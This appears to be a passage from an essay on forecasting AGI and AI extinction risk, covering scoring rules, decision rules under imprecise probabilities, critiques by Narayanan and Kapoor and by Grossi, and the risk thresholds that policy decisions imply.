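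One public forecast for 2026 does give a full distribution. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market on the hardest part of that test, put 57% on a score between 60% and 80% and only 4% on 90% or more. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on a corrected version of the problems. The market's logarithmic score on that outcome is $-\ln 0.04 = 3.2$, where lower is better. Equal probabilities on the market's eight ranges would have scored 2.1. One question is weak evidence about the market's general skill, but this miss shows how a distribution can concentrate on middling scores and put too little probability on the highest ones.

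### When the answer still depends on the curve

If the funder has no view about 2029 beyond what the curves imply, she can keep all three. Her probability of AGI by 2029 is then *imprecise*, a range from 1.1% to 3.3%, and the emergency plan's net value ranges from a loss of \$0.9 million to a gain of \$1.3 million. She still needs a rule for making a decision based on these ranges.

One cautious rule is to fund the plan only if it looks worthwhile under every curve, and by that rule she should reject it. Another is to prepare for the worst curve, under which doing nothing would cost \$3.3 million on average. The plan costs \$2 million, so she should fund it. A third rule minimises the largest possible regret. Funding the plan would be \$0.9 million worse than rejecting it under the lognormal, while rejecting it would be \$1.3 million worse than funding it under the Weibull, so she should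 again fund it.

A better plan can remove the need to choose a family. Suppose that the first part of the emergency plan would cost \$0.6 million and prevent 60% of the harm, while the rest would cost \$1.4 million and prevent the remaining 40%. The first part is then worth funding even at 1.1%, and the rest isn't worth funding even at 3.3%, so she can fund only the first part. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of robust strategy under deep uncertainty.

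Keeping a set of distributions also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which curves belong in it, and under the worst-case rule the most pessimistic curve determines every decision. A wide set may not favor any option. It can also lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose she puts an event's probability anywhere between 10% and 90%. One bet wins \$6 if the event happens and loses \$4 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of \$2, but if she accepts only bets that look good at every probability in her range, she rejects each one when it is offered separately.

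The choice of distribution also affects how much we lose by delaying a decision. Under the Weibull, about a quarter of the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls in the first year, so a plan that starts a year late loses about a quarter of its expected benefit, compared with only 3% under the lognormal.

### Objections to giving any number

Some critics think governments shouldn't use probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can count similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. She can calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. Or she can offer her own judgment, but judgments vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle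 half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

They accept that such forecasts may help private decision-makers. But they object that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a guess isn't such a reason. They also suspect the numbers are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it.

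They argue that a good record on other questions can't settle who is right, partly because scores barely penalize overestimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that the second never reports less than 1%. Showing that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. But those figures assume the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough, of which only about 1,000 need a true probability below 1%.

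Larger errors are easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, her probabilities are suspect, since that result had only a 5% chance if she was right. But nobody has hundreds of resolved questions that resemble human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) favour forecasting tournaments, but concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that these are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good substitute questions are hard to find. The 2022 tournament supports this concern, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

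Under the logarithmic score, an unsure forecaster's best report is the mean of her distribution, as a footnote to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay acknowledges. The mean is also the figure to use for a bet. Their essay is therefore not quite right to argue that the score pushes her towards the top of her range because the penalty is infinite if she says 0% and the event happens.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects to the structure of such estimates. He examines a model in which humanity survives if any one of four things happens: technology stalls, people ban dangerous research, AI systems turn out to have safe goals, or people reliably detect and disable the unsafe ones. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is $0.5^4 = 6.25\%$. Grossi then changes the list while remaining just as ignorant about each item:

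| Change to the model | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.25% |
| Half the ways of overseeing AI need AI with safe goals, so they fail if it lacks them | 9.4% |
| A third of them need safe goals and a third need a ban | 10.4% |
| Add one unknown way to survive, with a 50% chance of failing | 3.1% |
| Add four unknown ways instead | 0.39% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 27. Since nobody can say how many unknown ways to survive there are, Grossi concludes that we can't assign them a probability or a range, and that we probably can't do so for the overall risk either. He adds that our responses may change the risk. For example, a failed attempt to ban research could leave people with outdated methods for overseeing the AI that somebody eventually builds.

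The table is good evidence against assigning 50% to every item on a list, a weakness flat priors share, but it is weaker evidence against using judgment. A forecaster can decide how likely it is that something unforeseen saves us and keep that total however many items she divides it into. To lower the risk from 6.25% to below 1%, she would have to give unforeseen rescues more than an 84% chance. The model also leaves out unforeseen ways to fail, which would raise the risk.

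### The probabilities that decisions imply

The usual reply to these objections is that refusing to state probabilities doesn't make inaction neutral, because a decision implies something about them anyway. If a precaution costs $C$ and would remove a risk of losing $L$, then someone who compares expected costs and turns it down is acting as if the risk were below $C/L$. A government that won't spend \$10 billion to remove the risk of a catastrophe it values at \$10 trillion is acting as if that risk were below 0.1%.

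Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high.

This reply is limited because a decision shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold, and only if they weigh expected losses. A government might instead reject a restriction because it would violate people's rights, whatever the risk. The reply also doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate, so it doesn't meet the demand for public justification.

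The threshold is still useful because people can often agree on whether the risk is above or below it. With a threshold of 0.1%, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament would both support the \$10 billion precaution, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the precaution would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1%, and they would disagree. Another reader of the essay pointed out that P(doom) doesn't measure how much a policy would change the risk. The risk without any precautions is also hard to define, because companies already try to make their AI systems controllable so they can sell them.
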